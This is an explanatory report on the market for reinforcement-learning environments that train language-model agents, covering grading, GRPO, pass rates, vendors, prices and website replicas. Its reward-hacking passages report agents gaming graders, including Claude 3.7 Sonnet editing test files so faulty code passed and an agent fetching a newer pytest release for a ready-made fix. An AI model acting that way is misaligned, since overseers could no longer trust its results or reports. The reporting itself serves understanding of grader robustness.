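# The growth of commercial reinforcement-learning environments for training language-model agents, 2024–2026

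## What a reinforcement-learning environment is and how it trains an agent

A reinforcement-learning environment is software in which an AI model practises a kind of work, such as repairing a program or filling in a spreadsheet, while a grader scores each attempt. Since 2024, the companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have used environments to turn those models into agents. An agent operates software to carry out a job over many steps, rather than only answering in text. The companies build some environments themselves and buy others from specialist vendors.

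A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. This sets initial values for its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task, the grader scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. This requires a task, a place to attempt it and a reliable score, but no demonstration of the right method.

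### One spreadsheet task

*Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment built around Microsoft Excel and includes an agent's attempt at a simple task. The workbook has two sheets. The agent is asked to compare cell B1 on both sheets and, if the two match, to copy the value in D1 of the second sheet into the blank D1 of the first.

The environment here consists of Excel, the workbook and a sandbox for running Python code. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for the research group Epoch AI. They define an environment by the actions the model can take and the context that determines what those actions do. A task is one instruction together with its grader. One environment can hold many tasks. Chi and colleagues collected 5,928 for theirs, starting from questions on an Excel help forum. Some producers, however, count each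 task's container as a separate environment.

The agent acts by calling functions known as tools. Chi and colleagues provide eight, including tools that read a range of cells, fill a range with a formula and run Python. A program called the harness connects the model to the tools. It presents the tools to the model, passes back their results and manages the model's memory. Their harness allows up to 20 reading calls at once but only one writing call at a time, so that edits cannot collide. It also instructs the agent to inspect, edit and then verify.

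A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. In the published rollout, the agent read cell B1 on both sheets and found the address "124 bent street" in each. It then read D1 on the second sheet, which held 15100, and ran a short script that wrote this value into the first sheet and reopened the file to check it.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ⟩. In the spreadsheet case, S is the set of states the workbook could be in, A is the set of actions, and P is the probability of each next state after an action. R is the reward. Ω and O describe what the agent can observe, which is less than the whole state because a call that reads two cells returns only those cells. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. The goal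 of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward, where a policy is a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action.

The grader (some sources call it a verifier) opens the finished workbook in Excel, recalculates it and compares the designated cells with a reference workbook. Numbers must match after rounding to two decimals, and text must match exactly. The rollout earns 1 if every cell matches and 0 otherwise. The agent's own report of success does not affect the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

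Programs of this kind are cheap to run, fast and consistent, but they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. When a task has no single right answer, developers often use a second model as the grader and give it a rubric, a written list of criteria. *DUET* (2026) includes instructions for a model that grades Excel work from 0 to 10. The model must establish what a correct result should contain before it opens the output, then compare the original and finished workbooks cell by cell. Model graders cost more to run, their scores vary from run to run, and they are easier to fool. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek did not use them for training on mathematics and code because it had found them open to reward hacking in large training runs.

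Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the task intended. In the spreadsheet task, an agent that copied 15100 across without comparing the addresses would pass, because the grader checks only the final cell. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a bug in an old version of pytest, a testing program, and instead installed a newer release and looked there for the finished fix. Patel and AJ's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited test files so that its faulty code would pass. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment.

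### How scores change the weights

A score of 1 or 0 tells the training algorithm little until it has something to compare the score with. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict how well an attempt should go. In February 2024 *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the average score of the group serves as the yardstick. Each rollout then receives an "advantage":

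advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the agent attempts the spreadsheet task eight times, each time in a fresh copy of the workbook, and succeeds twice. Each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. The successes are 0.75 above the mean and the failures 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is therefore (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73 for each success and −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58 for each failure. In proportion to these numbers, the algorithm raises the probability of the tokens the model produced in the two successful rollouts and lowers it for those in the other six, but it caps how far one update can move the model.

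| Successes in 8 rollouts | Mean reward | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none occurred |

Training reinforces a success more strongly the rarer it is in its group. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) explains that GRPO applies the final result to every action in the rollout, so a pointless look at an empty column is reinforced as much as the step that solved the task. Useful steps become distinguishable from idle ones only over many groups. If one of the two successes came from cheating, the cheating is also credited with +1.73.

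Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing gives extra weight to tasks where nearly all attempts get the same result. Leaving the division out removes that bias but shrinks the signal from tasks that the model almost always fails, where a rare success may be most instructive. The robot-training run in *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026) used groups of eight and did not divide. Without the division, the advantages in the example above would be +0.75 and −0.25. The large closed laboratories may use a different method, as Patel and AJ expected them to stay with in-house variants of PPO.

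Training can improve an agent's score less than better software around the model does. Chi and colleagues tested a small open model with 4 billion parameters on SpreadsheetBench, a public set of 912 spreadsheet tasks. Before any training, the spreadsheet harness raised its score from 12.0% to 15.6%, and the full set of tools raised it to 19.3%. Sixty steps of reinforcement learning then brought it to 23.4%. Training accounts for only 4.1 of the 11.4 points gained, so before-and-after scores are weak evidence of an environment's effect unless the harness and tools stayed the same.

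### Why buyers want tasks that are hard but solvable

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the task then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. The advantages are also 0 if all eight rollouts succeed, but this matters less because the model can already do the task.

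Generating groups in which all rollouts pass or all fail uses a lot of compute. Each training step of MiMo-V2.6 takes 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts apiece, or about 25,000 rollouts, and a typical rollout runs to more than 100,000 tokens. For the larger of the two models in the series, generating rollouts took 43.8% of the compute used for reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's system discards these groups after generating them. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and found that relative performance fell as the share of problems without a single correct rollout rose (a correlation of −0.86). A weaker model also fails more problems, so the correlation does not establish the cause, but it is consistent with all-fail groups providing no training signal in GRPO.

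What counts, then, is a task's pass rate, the share of rollouts that the grader accepts. At a pass rate *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a task with a 2% pass rate this gives:

- 15% with 8 rollouts
- 28% with 16 rollouts
- 73% with 64 rollouts
- 92% with 128 rollouts

The lowest useful pass rate therefore depends on how many attempts a laboratory will pay for. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A laboratory might retire a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%, because harder tasks make better use of the same computing power. By the formula, a task at that rate would still almost always produce a mix of successes and failures, since all 16 attempts in a group would succeed only about 0.3% of the time. Both limits are working rules from interviews,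 and laboratories may set different ones.

A pass rate of zero does not always disqualify a task. One interviewee described a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, in which the model becomes able to solve the first group as it improves. But a task with a zero pass rate may also be impossible. Anthropic treats a strong model's failure in 100 out of 100 attempts as a likely sign of a faulty instruction or grader, and recommends writing a reference solution that passes. A vendor can also have a person solve the task blind.

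Cai and colleagues tried to teach small language models to solve problems they previously could not. They gave the models 256 attempts at each mathematics problem, picked 20 problems near the limit of what the models could solve, and trained the models on a stronger model's solutions before returning to reinforcement learning. The share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

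A task's pass rate depends on the model attempting it, so tasks become less useful for training as models improve. One model may pass a task in 5% of attempts and its successor in 80%, at which point the laboratory needs a harder task.

### Benchmarks and worked examples

The same environment can also serve as a benchmark. The agent attempts the tasks and the grader scores them, but the model's weights don't change. Even easy tasks can be useful here. Anthropic runs tasks with pass rates near 100% as regression tests to check whether a new version has lost an old skill.

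A third use of environments is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a given example. A laboratory collects successful rollouts and trains the model on them, as DeepSeek did with selected outputs when making R1. One good rollout is enough for this, whereas reinforcement learning needs several with different results. Supervised fine-tuning therefore suits tasks for which good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. Most demand is still for reinforcement learning, and an employee of one environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for it outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. A startup founder told them that laboratories behind the leaders lean more towards supervised training because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. Vendors often do not know which use a customer intends.

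### From mathematics to office work

Barber and Denain trace the present wave to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September and reported that it solved 74% of the problems in a US mathematics competition at the first attempt, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a recipe for R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning alone, with 16 attempts at each question and simple rules for grading. Its accuracy on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to use tools and decide when to use them (OpenAI, 2025). By October 2026 Xiaomi was training a single model on programming, professional office work, visual design and computer security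 in the same run, with thousands of environments for the office work alone. An office task needs files, working software and a grader that can inspect the result, while a mathematics problem needs little more than a question and an answer key. Barber and Denain found that demand for environments of the office kind was growing strongly.

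## Who builds environments, who buys them and what they cost

Laboratories get their environments from four sources: start-ups that specialise in them, older companies that began by selling human-labelled data, the laboratories' own staff, and software companies that help build replicas of their own products. Most of the trade is private, so outsiders learn about it from interviews, investors and press reports.

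Most of the detail in this section comes from two accounts. For the Epoch AI study, Barber and Denain held calls with nine people, received written answers from nine more and asked another four to check the findings. They quote their interviewees anonymously, and some of their prices come from a single person. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe the market in January 2026. They present many of their claims about individual buyers as their own beliefs and cite no supporting documents.

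### Four kinds of builder

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 start-ups selling environments. Almost all had raised only a first round of outside money, employed fewer than 20 people and served one to three customers. Some hire developers overseas to copy the interface of a site such as DoorDash. Others imitate workplace software such as Slack, Salesforce or Gmail, and a laboratory can combine several of these imitations. For example, an agent might be halfway through writing code when it receives a Slack message with a request for a different feature. Mechanize concentrates on software engineering, while HUD sells tools that turn existing programs into environments. Most of these companies keep their products closed, but Prime Intellect publishes its environments openly.

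Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing are older data firms that built their businesses on people who write and grade examples for AI models. Their advantage in the new market is their workforce. A laboratory that suddenly needs thousands of law or accounting tasks can get them from such a firm faster than it can hire lawyers and accountants. Mercor (2026) says its network has more than five million experts, who write tasks and graders. According to Barber and Denain, finding experts is easier than managing them. A vendor has to keep contractors motivated, check their work and make sure they aren't passing it to a chatbot. One founder said the difficulty of producing more tasks that were good enough limited the company's revenue.

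Scale AI was once among the largest of these firms, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. According to Kourabi and Patel, Meta then absorbed most of the company, and several other laboratories largely stopped using it because they did not want Meta to learn what data they were buying. Surge, Mercor and others took over much of that work.

The laboratories also build environments themselves. This avoids paying a vendor's margin, keeps training priorities secret and makes sense where the laboratory already has the expertise, as in AI research. One founder told Barber and Denain that in-house work had recently increased substantially. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, can turn its users' activity into training tasks. OpenAI is assembling its own team to produce human data, and xAI has advertised for "AI tutors" since it launched. Vendors' revenue excludes this work, so it understates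 the total amount of environment-building.

Software companies know the quirks of their own products better than any outsider. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe. They think such partners probably help create environments or tasks, but they do not know the terms. Other companies resist automated use of their products. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent, and Google has tightened limits on automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes them harder to copy. Google itself has less need for copies because it owns Sheets, Docs and Drive.

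### How the buyers differ

Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new vendor's first customer, offering an exclusive contract and sometimes advice on building environments. They suggest that Anthropic wants many suppliers because competition lowers prices and the suppliers' investors bear part of the cost. Managing so many vendors takes work, so Anthropic has built a platform for dealing with them and, Kourabi and Patel believe, requires most to use specified sandbox software. It still buys mainly for coding, but it has added computer use and biology.

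OpenAI appears to use fewer vendors but spend more on data overall. It has bought hundreds of website replicas to develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for users. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams drive purchases, mostly of environments for coding, computer use and machine-learning work.

Smaller American buyers include Nvidia, which trains its own Nemotron models. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Explores Stake in AI Data Provider Mercor At $20B Valuation*, summarising a report in The Information, says that Nvidia paid Mercor millions of dollars in one quarter and also bought from Turing and Scale AI. These payments were for data from human experts, and the article does not mention environments. Businesses outside the AI industry rarely buy environments directly. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), an investment firm's analysis, describes them as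 paying for a finished agent that its supplier trained in environments.

Chinese laboratories also buy from American vendors, and ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* identifies at least nine that sell to them. Selling another copy of an environment costs a vendor almost nothing, and environments lose value as models improve, so vendors have reason to sell them quickly and to many customers. Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets them avoid paying for environments that turn out to be faulty. AfterQuery reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annualised revenue from China, while Mercor's share was 2% in the second quarter of 2026.

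Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. That figure covers all data services, and there is no separate estimate for environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

### Prices

| What the buyer pays for | Reported price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
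| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | one interviewee of Barber and Denain |
| One task | $200–2,000 | several of their interviewees |
| One exceptionally complex software task | $20,000, rarely | one founder |
| A contract with one vendor | $300,000–500,000 | one researcher |
| A contract with one vendor, per quarter | often $1 million or more | one founder |
| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price | two founders, independently |

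Tasks can easily cost more than the software they run in. A replica of an office application may support hundreds of tasks. At the quoted rates, 300 tasks would cost between $60,000 and $600,000, while a simple website would cost $20,000. OpenAI's website purchases were therefore cheap by industry standards, at about $2 million per hundred sites.

The software also lasts longer than the tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe website replicas as one-time purchases that a laboratory reuses for later models, whereas tasks become too easy as models improve. Jerry Wu, who runs Halluminate, a vendor of finance environments, estimates that the complexity of its environments must roughly double every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) lists longer attempts, harder reasoning and more files among the ways to add complexity.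 A laboratory with a complete set of replicas would therefore still need to buy new tasks.

To build coding environments, vendors also have to buy code. According to ChinaTalk, they spend heavily on companies' private repositories, which record real bugs and how engineers fixed them. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers acquire defunct start-ups just for their code.

The premium for exclusivity makes sense because the vendor gives up sales to other laboratories. According to Wu, four of the five leading closed American laboratories are paying customers of Halluminate. A vendor that could sell the same environment to four or five such customers would have to charge a single buyer about four or five times the normal price to earn as much. The buyer gets an environment its rivals cannot train on and keeps its priorities private, but the vendor can still apply what it learned from building it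 when a competitor orders something similar.

Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Barber and Denain report an estimate from Mechanize that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute per task during reinforcement learning. If a $200 task has a faulty grader, the laboratory may waste twelve times the purchase price in compute. This is a good reason to pay more for careful work, though Mechanize sells tasks and benefits when buyers accept the argument. Quality varies widely. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that vendors often use AI to produce buggy copies of websites, and that many environments on the market are useless as a result.

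### Funding and acquisitions in 2026

During 2026 the older data firms moved further into environments, partly by buying specialists. In February Mercor acquired Sepal AI, which made training data, benchmarks and environments, according to *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026), an announcement by Orrick, the law firm that advised Mercor. According to Shao, Scale AI wrote in the same month that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved reinforcement-learning environments. Scale AI's statement included no revenue figure, and an environment may be a small part of a project that "involves" one, so the statement is better evidence of a change in what customers ask for than of the size of the market.

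On 19 March, Deeptune, a New York start-up that imitates workplace software, announced a $43 million funding round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, also invested his own money. On 9 July, Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune for an undisclosed price. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) quotes Foody as saying that buying the company had been in many ways his main motive for investing.

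Deeptune builds the software for an environment, and Mercor's experts write the tasks and graders. According to Mercor, Deeptune had recreated "hundreds of enterprise applications" in two years. This figure does not measure how many tasks the applications contain or how faithfully each one imitates the original.

Other specialists raised money in the second half of the year:

- Bespoke Labs announced $40 million in July. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, explains that this total combines a new round led by Wing VC with an earlier one led by the investment firm 8VC. The company simulates whole businesses, with their code, logs, support tickets and email.
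- Halluminate announced $30 million on 1 October. It had nine employees and, according to Wu, annualised revenue in the middle of the eight-figure range.
- Plato announced $16 million on 28 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports that it pays professionals to recreate their own jobs, including customer support, accounting and healthcare administration.

Together with Deeptune's, these rounds total $129 million. On 10 November, Mercor announced that it had raised nearly six times as much, $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Some of that money is for a different business, which tests and improves agents for ordinary companies.

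Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which buy or might buy environments, invested personally in two sellers, Bespoke Labs and Halluminate.

Mercor's accounts show how heavily a large vendor can depend on a few customers. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Mercor's gross revenue, before payments to its experts, at $614 million for the first half of 2026. About 91% came from companies that develop foundation models, and about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach there in March. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, gives a figure of $2 billion, but this is annual recurring revenue, which is projected from current business. Neither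 figure separates environments from Mercor's other services.

Fortune (2026) cites a projection that the reinforcement-learning market will grow from $11.6 billion in 2025 to more than $90 billion in 2034. That forecast covers reinforcement learning in general, including tools, so it does not show how much laboratories pay for environments.

### Did Anthropic spend $1 billion?

The most widely repeated number in the industry comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This does not establish that Anthropic budgeted or spent the money. Other coverage repeats the claim without adding independent evidence. Shafaq News' *AI race fuels $1B push for training environments*, summarising TechCrunch, also describes a discussion among Anthropic's leaders. By December ForkLog was citing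 rumours of "up to" $1 billion, and in March 2026 Fortune attributed similar plans to "major labs".

$1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. Paying for the software would barely reduce that number, since a thousand website replicas and a hundred complex products would together cost $50 million, or 5% of the total. Exclusivity could reduce it much more. Barber and Denain do not specify whether the usual task price includes exclusive use. If it does not, and Anthropic paid four to five times as much for every task to get it, $1 billion would buy between 100,000 and 1.25 million tasks.

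The cost of training makes the top of the first range hard to believe. At Mechanize's figure of $2,400 of compute per task, training on 500,000 tasks would cost $1.2 billion, and training on 5 million would cost $12 billion. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute for all purposes in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Spending rose quickly in 2026, but even at that year's pace, training on 5 million tasks would have used roughly all of Anthropic's estimated compute for training, research and internal work. Laboratories may well spend less than $2,400 on a cheap task, so this is not a firm limit, but a $1 billion purchase would more plausibly have meant hundreds of thousands of tasks than several million.

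In January 2026, Wing VC gave a much lower estimate of what Anthropic was actually paying, "tens of millions" of dollars a year, and expected laboratories' spending to grow three to five times into 2026. Even if that meant $90 million, fivefold growth would bring it to only $450 million. Wing VC does not explain how it reached its estimate. It has a financial interest in the industry as an investor in Bespoke Labs, but that would normally favour a higher figure.

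The two numbers may also measure different things. Wing VC's estimate covers vendors that focus on coding and computer use. It may leave out much of what Anthropic pays the large data firms, and it excludes the cost of Anthropic's own staff. A broader definition can produce a far larger total. For example, ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030 on human experts and environments combined.

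The known contracts fit the lower estimate better, at least for specialist start-ups. If Anthropic divided $1 billion equally among a dozen vendors, each would receive about $21 million a quarter. The contracts that Barber and Denain heard about were mostly in the hundreds of thousands or low millions. If Halluminate's revenue is around $50 million a year and comes mainly from four laboratories, each pays it an average of roughly $3 million a quarter. To reach $1 billion, Anthropic would have needed far more vendors, much larger contracts or heavy spending at firms such as Mercor and Surge. For comparison, Mercor's revenue from all foundation-model developers, across all its services, was about $560 million in the first half of 2026.

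Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, disclosed much more about its spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from it that compute cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, of which at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. The breakdown has no separate line for environments, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 2025 report. The disputed sum, $1 billion a year, would equal about 8% of what Anthropic was spending on compute for those three purposes.

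## Replicas of websites, office software and finance work

A replica is a working imitation of a website or application that agents can practise on. Barber and Denain found that many environments for office work rely on replicas of products such as Slack and the business software SAP. Copying a product takes a lot of routine programming, which Kourabi and Patel say is why laboratories leave much of it to outside companies.

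### Why agents train on copies

Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* warns that an agent at the start of training will click random buttons, delete data or buy $5,000 items on the open web.

Real websites also change, both when their owners redesign them and when agents use them. Suppose eight rollouts try to buy the last blue shirt in a real shop. Only one can succeed, however well the others perform, so GRPO would reward luck. A replica can give every rollout its own shop with one shirt in stock. *REAL*, a public benchmark, offers copies of 11 popular websites that respond to the same action in the same way every time.

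The third reason is that many sites block agents. Gehan reports in *Amazon Locks Down Against Google’s AI Shopping Agents* that Amazon added language to its website's code to ward off Google's agents, after doing the same to agents from Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI. Many other websites treated shopping agents as bots and blocked them, according to The Information. Amazon has a commercial motive, since an agent that shops for a customer doesn't look at advertisements. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel wrote that OpenAI was negotiating for access to Amazon's shop, and they expected Google, Meta, Microsoft and X to restrict agents as far as they could. A replica avoids these blocks during training, but the finished agent still needs access to the real shop.

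Owners of the originals may also object to the copies. In an article about replica builders, Cade Metz of The New York Times reported that lawyers at United Airlines had noticed an almost perfect imitation of the company's website.

### How a replica works

The builder first copies the interface, often only in part. The start-up Halluminate reproduces only the site interactions that its chosen tasks need, according to AI Engineer's company profile *Halluminate*.

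The builder fills the database behind the interface with invented products, customers or messages. These records determine which tasks are possible. Amazon AGI Lab gives the example of buying the cheapest blue cotton shirt in size M. The agent has to search, filter and compare prices over several pages, so the shop needs many shirts that almost match the request.

Builders can produce many tasks by changing the details in a template. Turing's *Building Production-Grade Web Environments for Computer-Use Agent RL Training* describes more than 500 tasks for imitation food-delivery and retail sites, made from more than 100 templates. That is about five tasks per template, so there are fewer different jobs than tasks.

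To let the agent act, the vendor HUD puts existing software into a container, which runs the same way on any suitable machine. According to Kourabi and Patel, the container's lower layer is the software itself, such as a browser, a game or Google Sheets, and its upper layer is a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to offer an application's functions to a model as tools. When the model calls click(x, y), the server clicks at that point and returns what the agent can now observe. The system records every call and observation, and laboratories can reuse these records in later training.

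HUD has since made the design more general, so that MCP is one of several ways an agent can connect to an environment. In the version HUD now documents, the environment first lists its tasks and the connections it offers. It supplies a prompt at the start of each task and a reward at the end. The agent works through whichever connections it needs, such as a command line, MCP tools, browser controls, a full screen with mouse and keyboard, or a robot. A laboratory can therefore change its harness without rebuilding the environment.

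Operating software through its screen trains different skills from calling tools. An agent that adds a customer to an accounting program through the screen must find the right form and notice whether the form has saved. Scale AI's *Complete guide to using the Scale Gymnasium Web interface* lists a tool called quickbooks_create_customer, with which the agent only has to supply the right details. Tools are simpler, but some business software can only be operated through its screens.

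The environment returns to its starting data between attempts. Scale AI provides a reset command for this and lets customers run many containers in parallel. Each session has its own data, so one rollout cannot read or alter another's.

### Grading the final state

The database makes many replica tasks easy to grade. Scale AI's *Website Verifiers* describes three kinds of check for its imitation websites:

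| Check | What the grader examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | the database | the shop has a new order marked "completed" |
| Log | recorded clicks, entries and page visits | the agent clicked "Submit" |
| Rubric | the agent's answer, read by a model | the answer summarises the calendar accurately |

A log check by itself is weak evidence, because a click on "Submit" may have no effect. A state check is stronger, but it can still miss damage elsewhere in the database. *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents*, an Amazon article, describes a stricter test for sending an email. The agent passes only if it has created exactly one new email record and has not created, changed or deleted any unrelated record.

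Even that test can miss dangerous steps if it checks only the final state. An agent could delete a file and restore it, or try several passwords before finding the right one, and still leave an acceptable database. In *From RL to IRL* (Mishra, 2026), a researcher at Amazon AGI Lab recommends also scoring the intermediate steps and penalising dangerous ones. The vendor Plato checks both the result and whether the agent followed the rules, according to Stanciuc.

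### From single websites to whole jobs

OpenAI bought replicas of hundreds of websites for ChatGPT Agent, the largest such collection reported. Kourabi and Patel do not name the sites or say how many tasks they contain. The workplace products they list as copied include Slack, Salesforce, Gmail, Microsoft OneDrive, Discord and the command-line tools that engineers use to control Amazon's cloud service.

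Published collections are much smaller. Scale AI offers four imitation websites, three desktop operating systems and more than 45 MCP servers, which together provide over 300 tools. *REAL* has 112 tasks for its 11 sites. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, has nine applications with 457 functions, according to *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026). AppWorld's 457 functions are not comparable with OpenAI's hundreds of sites, because a function may only fetch one calendar entry.

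Most jobs involve more than one application, so builders also connect replicas. Plato simulates whole jobs in fields such as finance and human resources, and it pays professionals to recreate them. Its public descriptions do not include the number of workplaces or tasks.

Foody explains in *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* how his company, Mercor, makes a legal environment. A lawyer from a large firm writes a scenario based on a real project and outlines the messages, emails and files it would involve. Models help write the documents, which Mercor then loads into copies of Google's office applications. In one task, the agent must read this material to work out an oil-tanker company's maximum liability. The task belongs to a benchmark of investment banking, management consulting and corporate law work, which Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues (2026) present in *APEX-Agents*.

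Mercor also used 1,800 tasks of this type for training. According to Foody, the corporate-law score of GLM 4.7, a Chinese open model, rose from 4.7% to 26.6% after a run that cost about $500,000 in compute. He did not say whether the test tasks were separate from the training tasks, so the gain may have come partly from familiarity with the material. The run cost about $280 per task, far less than the $2,400 that Mechanize estimates laboratories spend.

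Foody said that certain leading laboratories "might buy" 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, the price Foody mentioned for law tasks, one laboratory buying at that rate would spend $1.2 billion a year, or 60% of Mercor's reported annual recurring revenue. Several customers could not all be buying at that rate and price, so the 50,000 figure probably describes a large order rather than steady monthly purchases.

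### Halluminate's finance environments

Halluminate began with consumer websites. It worked with the company Yutori to build Westworld, a set of simulated shopping and travel sites, and published 100 tasks for it. Halluminate now focuses on finance.

In August 2026 Halluminate released a benchmark on due diligence, the investigation that a buyer makes before acquiring a company. Julio Pereyra (2026), announcing a similar benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, estimates that due diligence costs between $50 billion and $200 billion a year worldwide. Practising deal professionals wrote and reviewed the 88 tasks in Halluminate's benchmark, using anonymised private-equity transactions. Agents work with both desktop applications and tools.

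Shao reports that the best of seven leading models averaged 51% on the tasks. If the grader gives partial credit, a model could earn that score while fully completing far fewer than half of them.

In one task, the agent has to mark up changes to a statement of work, a contract that sets out what a supplier will deliver. The agent has a data room of 160 files, 21 emails in nine threads and four sets of meeting notes. The terms of the deal change during the correspondence, so the agent has to work out which instructions are the latest, apply them, and leave alone the clauses that nobody meant to change.

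Across the benchmark, agents left out required changes, used the wrong method of analysis or relied on information that a later document had replaced. Halluminate looks for weaknesses like these and builds training environments around them. To train an agent to notice outdated terms, for example, the company could invent dozens of deals in which the price changes at different points, sometimes in an email and sometimes in a meeting. The grader would check the final contract against the last agreed price. New deals are necessary because a model trained on the 88 benchmark tasks could score well by remembering them.

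Shao gives no scores from before and after training, so the benchmark is good evidence that models struggled with this work in August 2026, but not that training in Halluminate's environments fixes the problem.

Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, says the complexity of environments needs to double every six to eight months. He calls this the "Moore's law of environments", after the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. At that rate, complexity would grow by a factor of 2.8 to 4 each year. If all of that growth came from adding files, the 160-file data room would need about 450 to 640 files a year later. No agreed measure of complexity exists to test Wu's estimate against.

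### Grading with rubrics

A database check can confirm that an agent sent a contract, but not whether the contract is good. For work like this, vendors have an expert write a rubric that a model uses for grading. The criteria for the contract might include whether the agent used the latest fee, updated the delivery date and preserved the liability clause.

A high total score can hide a serious mistake. Suppose the rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and one attempt gets everything right except the fee. It scores 0.9, although the client could not sign the contract. If the other attempts in its group average 0.7, GRPO will reinforce the attempt with the wrong fee. Whoever writes the rubric can prevent this by giving no reward to any contract with the wrong fee, but must realise in advance that the fee matters that much.

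Rubrics also have to allow for different good answers. Foody gives the example of a slide deck, where there might be ten good approaches and dozens of possible mistakes. A rubric that is too narrow penalises good decks that the rubric's author did not anticipate, and one that is too vague lets poor decks pass. To test a rubric, Mercor generates ten attempts with the model it wants to improve, scores them, and has people and other models check the scores. Mercor wants the rubric to rank attempts in the same order as human experts would.

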